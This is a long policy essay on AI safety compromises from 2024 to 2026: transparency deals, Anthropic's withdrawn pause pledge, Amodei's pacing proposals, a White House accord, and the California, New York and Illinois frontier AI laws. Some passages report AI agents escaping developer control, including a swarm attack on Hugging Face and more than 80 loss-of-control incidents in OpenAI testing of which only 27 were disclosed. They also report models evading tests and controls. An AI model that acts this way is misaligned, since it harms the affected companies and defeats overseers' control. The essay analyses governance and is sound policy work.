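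Ball and Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, without explaining how they had achieved it. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their reasons for believing the models would not cause a catastrophe. Staff who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection based on that in SB 1047. Ball therefore accepted part of a bill he had opposed. Kokotajlo accepted a plan in which regulators would not have to approve a company's safety case, companies could remove sensitive details, and the scheme could be entirely voluntary.

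This was real agreement on policy, but it was easier to reach because it postponed the hardest decision. If a company announced that its model could help design a biological weapon, Ball and Kokotajlo might still disagree about whether the government should stop it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* presents this delay as useful, with disclosure as a way to collect evidence on whether more regulation is needed. That is reasonable if the evidence arrives before the danger and somebody has the authority to act on it. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* counts Ball, Kokotajlo and Bengio among a growing number of experts who call for transparency, so Ball and Kokotajlo were not alone in supporting it.

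In November 2025, proponents of the two best-known rival accounts of AI's future published a joint text, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that it was hard to find a middle ground with the scenario *AI 2027*, because it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another. In the joint text, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, did not try to average their forecasts. The *AI 2027* team still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, perhaps through superintelligence, and Kapoor and Narayanan still did not.

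They looked instead for statements that would be true on either view. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The agreement is conditional, so it holds whether or not anyone builds strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more, because in their original essay they had doubted that superintelligence was a useful concept.

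| Joint text | What the more worried side accepted | What the less worried side accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Disclosure without a regulator's approval, and possibly without a law | Publication of new capabilities and safety cases, and SB 1047's whistleblower protections | Whether SB 1047 was a good bill, and how to respond to an alarming disclosure |
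| Kapoor and colleagues, 2025 | AI may still fail at routine tasks in 2029, and its spread through the economy is generally good | Alignment is unsolved, and strong AGI soon would not be a normal technology | How soon strong AGI will arrive, and how fast AI will then change the world |

Kapoor and his co-authors also agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself, that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits, and that governments should be able to track the industry. They also wanted to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan had already supported several of these measures, so not every point of agreement was a concession.

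Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, which means that developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe and should limit what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits can keep the risk under control, but Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project does not. Both sides could therefore support the same limits in 2025 and later disagree about whether to build a more powerful system that relied on them.

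### Official consensus documents

Official documents have to satisfy many more people. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a meeting of researchers from universities, government institutes and AI companies, including some from the United States and China. More than 100 people helped write the resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, contributed alongside researchers from companies trying to build it.

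They could work together because they only had to agree on what to study, and could still disagree about what the studies would show or what governments should do about the results. For example, someone who wants a ban and someone who wants to release a model next month both have reasons to want better tests for deception. Rival companies can also share some of this research without giving away a commercial advantage. The consensus helps funders choose projects, but it doesn't settle whether a government should allow the next training run.

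The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies. Governments commissioned it after the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs the experts who write it. The second edition, published in February 2026, also had more than 100 contributors, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

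The report is mainly an attempt to agree on facts, and it treats predictions more cautiously. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept that statement, since it covers both their views. This is an honest record of the dispute, but a minister who reads only that experts disagree could use it to justify either a ban or doing nothing.

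Careful wording is most useful when it also explains what the disagreement depends on. If a statement said that experts disagree because some expect AI to improve too quickly for safeguards to keep up, the minister would have something to monitor. It would help even more if opponents agreed in advance which test results would count as evidence that safeguards were falling behind. They could do this while still disagreeing about whether those results will ever appear.

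## Can AI companies and their staff organise a slowdown?

Opponents who settle in advance what evidence would alarm them are partway to a *conditional commitment*, a promise to make a sacrifice if a stated danger sign or condition appears. AI companies could make such commitments because they decide when to train the next model. A company might keep developing AI but promise to stop if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. That promise would bind the company whatever its rivals did, so it could lose a lot by keeping it. Or the company might promise to slow down once its rivals agree to do the same, which is easier to promise because they may never agree.

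### Why neither company goes first

Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion in profits (all the numbers in this example are invented). They get half each if they develop AI at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost each company $200 billion. Its probability is 20% if both race, 12% if one does and 5% if neither does. If both race, each company's expected result is $50 billion − 0.2 × $200 billion = $10 billion. The table gives one company's expected result, in billions of dollars, for each combination of choices.

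| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 40 | −4 |
| Company races | 56 | 10 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, for 40 each, than race together, for 10 each. But each company gets more by racing whatever its rival does: 56 instead of 40 if the rival slows down, and 10 instead of −4 if the rival races. So both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

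A promise to slow down if the rival does can solve the problem, but only if each company can check on the other. Suppose both promise to slow down and one of them secretly races. If the other finds out at once, it races too, and the cheat gets 10. If the cheat isn't caught, it gets 56. Keeping the promise gets a company 40, so cheating is worse on average only if the chance of detection is above about 35%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat.

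A company may also take small steps alone. If a short delay cost it $2 billion in profits but lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and it valued that reduction at $4 billion, the company would gain even if its rival carried on. This suggests that companies will make modest delays on their own but avoid unconditional promises of large ones.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

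Anthropic made the best-known promise of the first kind. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and matched each level with safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original condition for pausing training, "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Other leading companies then published their own frameworks.

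The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with Level 3 protections, because its testers thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define Level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached Level 3. It had not published those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for Level 4.

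Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to tying itself to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he most wanted to. Such a commitment is meant to hold when it is hard to keep, but Anthropic dropped its pledge when its rivals' speed had made it so.

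Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, sets rules for outside review of them, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did apply the Level 3 protections. But it could still release the model when it applied them, and nobody has seen it keep a promise that would have left it behind its rivals.

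The new system soon produced a public disagreement. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already passed the point that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

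Without outside review, the public might never have heard about this. But the episode also reveals a weakness in any commitment that depends on a danger sign. Words such as "dramatic" leave room for judgement, and the company making that judgement would rather carry on. Opponents could reduce the problem by agreeing on a number beforehand, though a number can also measure the wrong thing.

### Employees ask for brakes

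On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that they wanted to be able to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

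The 2023 pause letter called for laboratories to stop immediately for six months. These employees asked for a way to slow down and left open whether anyone should use it. They made no commitments of their own, such as refusing to work on a model that failed its tests, and they addressed the US government rather than their employers. In the two-company example, they were asking for a way to check on rivals, without which a joint slowdown can't last.

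The letter is also weak evidence that staff can organise independently of management. Amodei signed it, along with Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and that pacing AI as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest". Management's support made the letter more influential in Washington, but because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, it doesn't show what staff would do if their company refused to slow down.

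Employees do have some power, because companies compete for them. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. In any case, this pressure works best for practices that require little sacrifice from a rival, and a long pause is not one of them.

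### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress. He said Anthropic had always sought "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, but that investing in safety was no longer enough by itself. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and progress had become much faster. His second was a fear that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

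METR later supported the first claim. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training computing power as an explanation. The second claim is a forecast, and Amodei gave no calculation for it.

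Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on better monitoring and containment, on alignment, on understanding what happens inside models, and on tests that models can't evade.

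His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which does not directly slow development but would let rivals check any later promise to slow down. For the second, Amodei suggested checkpoints. A developer whose model reached a certain level of ability could not advance it further or sell it until the developer had evidence that the model was safe. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that it would apply to every company.

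OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Altman's support was the most specific, because OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Earlier in the year, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call. The Indian Express did not name Mark Zuckerberg's Meta among the supporters.

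### An accord without a speed limit

Seventeen days later, leaders of all these companies signed the same document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

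- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed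 by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which explains how Huang and Trump could sign it. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in AI products. The leaders' agreement on inspection is still useful to anyone who wants a slowdown, because companies that let auditors in for ordinary safety reasons would find it easier to verify a slowdown later.

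### What had happened by December

Anthropic went furthest in keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. That access did not cover customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted material.

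Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR got better terms than others. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with a much narrower task, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. In October METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator who hopes for more work a reason to soften its criticism.

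In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, and suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds more evaluators as its models improve.

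METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing shows the limits of outside checks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the study began before Amodei's essay and is separate from the embedded team. METR published its conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it will apply to almost any evidence about what speeds up AI research, so outsiders will often have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

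Anthropic announced more steps on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, though safety research was exempt.

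Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60–90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. METR learned that Anthropic had finished three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. At that rate, a 14-day wait would delay using each model to develop the next, while a 90-day wait could prevent it entirely.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is modest compared with the speed-up METR found. Even if it had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old pace would still have produced roughly 1.7 times as much progress as a year at the old pace. METR's figures mostly describe the months before the September essay, so they can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

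In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit evaluators but thought neither company had delivered the full access it had described. The table lists separately what each company's leaders supported, what they promised, and what outsiders could see.

| Company | The call to slow down | Promises | Visible action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
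| Anthropic (Amodei) | Made it | Embedded evaluators, the accord, a training delay and a 14-day wait | METR's staff at work inside the company |
| OpenAI (Altman) | Supported it | Embedded evaluators and the accord | Some access for evaluators, but less than promised, according to Mowshowitz |
| Google (Hassabis) | Supported it | The accord | Four new frontier models since mid-October |
| xAI (Musk) | Supported it | The accord | None known |
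| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Not a named supporter | The accord | None known |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Opposed it | The accord | None known |

The accord permits Google's releases, but they show what Anthropic risks by waiting. Google released the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, during the delay, and claims that it ranks first on an index of coding agents.

### The case against pacing

Anthropic's critics note that its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it publicised the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, observes that the company had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. After the sale, the company presented the delay as proof of responsibility. Anthropic also released two new models ten days before the listing, so the products it was selling that season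 arrived on time. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the essay came out, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

The prospectus also supports Anthropic's case, as the blogger concedes, because a company that lies in one risks legal action. Anthropic probably did change its schedule, but it is the only source for both the old date and the new one, and it alone decides when it is satisfied enough to start. Amodei can reply that Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by his account, probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Motives are hard to establish either way, but METR's staff could settle the narrower question of whether Anthropic really delayed training if they checked the company's records and published the answer.

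Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, suspects, like Andreessen, that large companies want regulation to shut out newcomers, a danger known as regulatory capture. He also complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but none about controlling the officials who could stop it. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

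A rule that covers only frontier models would not apply to most start-ups, including one that makes videos, but it would burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Amodei's proposals are also less convenient for his company than Le Pogam suggests, since they would leave states free to pass stricter laws, and complying with them would not by itself shield companies from lawsuits. Le Pogam's point about officials deserves a better answer than Amodei has given. If an agency can extend a waiting period, the law should specify how often, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

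Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Rivals who agree to produce less or delay products usually break it, because customers then pay more for worse goods. Amodei admits that some useful coordination is "legally challenging", and he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety. A broad exemption would be dangerous, because executives who met to discuss a pause could also discuss prices. A waiting period that Congress imposed on all AI companies would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals.

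That would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6–12 months. Two complete 90-day stops would use up a six-month lead, though a waiting period would use up less of it because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei would protect the lead by limiting exports of advanced chips to China while negotiating with its government about safety. He counts a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents as a start. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. Neither has shown how an inspector would discover a secret Chinese training run, and the two-company example suggests that a deal will fail if the chance of discovery is too low.

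People near the pessimistic pole object that pacing makes the race respectable. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can copy good practices. He argues that others would build powerful AI without Anthropic, so the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. This is plausible if Anthropic improves its rivals' safety more than it speeds them up, but nobody has measured either effect.

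Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show whether rivals are his only reason for continuing, which would place him much closer to those who want a treaty, or whether he expects AI's benefits to justify the remaining risk. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but has said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He has not said what evidence would convince him of that.

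## What has compromise achieved in American states?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. Laws are harder to drop, and since 2025 the governors of California, New York and Illinois have each signed one on frontier AI safety. All three were compromises, and California's came only after a stricter bill had failed.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, reached Governor Newsom in late August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose), according to The Verge Today. Their developers would have had to:

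- take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or an extremely damaging cyberattack
- write, publish and follow a safety plan
- be able to shut down any model under their control
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026

The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The governor and legislature would have appointed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the system, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

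This was an intermediate policy by the standards of the wider debate, because a company could train a model of any size without a licence, provided it took the required precautions. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. After Wiener weakened the bill in response to Anthropic's criticisms, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

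OpenAI opposed it, telling Wiener in a letter that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce similarly said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the global hub of AI.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a risky setting. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".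 He didn't rule out a California-only law, as long as it was based on evidence.

### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state write better rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders verify companies' claims. It did not endorse any particular bill.

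Wiener had already introduced SB 53, then a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties that followed much of the group's advice. Two of the three organisations that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, according to the California Legislature. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

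The table compares the final versions of the two bills. The details of SB 53 come mostly from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
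| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and be able to shut models down | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat | The attorney general can sue over missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents |
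| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain these changes well. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from some duties. Neither text would cover a small, specialised model that could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 does meet his demand for adaptability by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. The larger change is that SB 53 mostly lets each developer choose its own precautions and requires it to be honest about them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough.

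The penalties also fell steeply. If the computing for a model cost $200 million, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to $20 million under SB 1047, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. But the state can impose the SB 53 penalty before any harm occurs, for example when a company fails to publish its framework.

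Wiener and his allies gave up the duty of care, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the new board and the rules for computing providers. Companies must now publish their safety plans and can be penalised for breaking them. This was a small concession for Anthropic and others that had published voluntary frameworks for years.

Companies can still rewrite their safety plans. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, summarised the law's requirement for companies to Fortune (2026) as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

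### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. The version passed in June would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

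Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The lawmakers passed the agreed amendments, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. The law now closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

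New York, however, went further than California in two respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write and enforce detailed rules, so it could make the law more demanding without a new vote. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois built on SB 53 and RAISE with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It too takes effect in January 2027, and it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets standards for auditors' competence and requires checks for conflicts of interest and published audit reports. It also strengthens whistleblower protection by requiring large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously, update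 them monthly on their complaints, and give directors a quarterly summary. The penalties match New York's.

The audits are the clearest example of regaining something California lost in 2024, but their purpose is narrow. According to Particle News, they verify whether companies meet their own safety commitments, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that kept weak promises. Annual checks may also be slow for this industry. In 2026 Anthropic finished an unreleased model every month or two, and at that rate it would finish six to twelve between audits.

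### Voluntary verification in California

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that took up his working group's advice on outside verification. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems and must have suitable expertise. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California State Senate called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country and described it as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

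An earlier draft of SB 813 would have set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have published two levels of standards, one for systems that comply with state law and a more advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The law Newsom signed instead puts an existing agency in charge of the scheme. SB 53 likewise omitted the Board of Frontier Models proposed in SB 1047.

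The two laws could still make compulsory audits easier to introduce. A state can't sensibly require audits if few people are qualified to do them, or if nobody can tell a serious auditor from one who approves everything. By 2028, companies looking for an auditor to meet Illinois's requirements may well choose one from California's register.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of compromise can describe this as a success in which moderates lost in 2024, won with a narrower bill, and then persuaded other states to build on it. Sceptics can reply that the industry accepted weak duties to avoid strong ones. Each account has support from some of the provisions.

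| Provision | Moderates built on transparency | Industry avoided stronger duties |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | All three states now require them | Leading companies already published frameworks, and can change them |
| Independent audits | Illinois requires them from 2028 | California's scheme is voluntary, and Illinois's auditors check companies' own promises |
| Regulator | New York's department can write new rules | California dropped two proposed oversight bodies |
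| Duty to prevent catastrophe | None survives | The governors' compromises removed it in California and New York |
| Penalties | States can impose them before harm occurs | They fell to $1–3 million |

The companies' later behaviour is better evidence than the provisions of whether they accepted SB 53 only as a shield. If they had, we would expect them to have fought any attempt to add to it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead supported the Illinois bill before the Hugging Face attack, which began a few days after Pritzker signed it. OpenAI went further after the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around their developers'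 own controls.

Self-interest could also explain these positions. Trade groups objected to the Illinois bill because of its liability rules, standards and effects on open-source work, and large companies can often leave such objections to their trade groups. OpenAI also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, and a company that helps write that standard can keep it tolerable for itself. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be amended when it was already in serious trouble over the attack.

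New York is the sceptics' strongest evidence. After California passed SB 53, Hochul used it as a weaker alternative to the bill awaiting her signature. SB 53 thus led to a weaker law in New York, but Illinois used it as the basis for a more demanding one. The companies could accept both results because neither state sets a standard for how safe a model must be before release.

Those who call compromise a success are therefore right about disclosure, where the rules are real and have become stricter, but the sceptics are right that the duty to prevent catastrophe, which was central to SB 1047, has not returned. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 1047, thinks this loss mattered. He told Mission Local that the bill could have led to compulsory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent incidents like OpenAI's. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found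 the flaws in OpenAI's testing environment, but SB 53 did not require anyone to check for them.

### Enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

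California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

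The complaint's title page cites two older laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances. Breaking another statute can count as an unfair practice, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. But the attack doesn't fit SB 53's definitions well. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the agents did that. OpenAI's proposed amendment would help close this gap.

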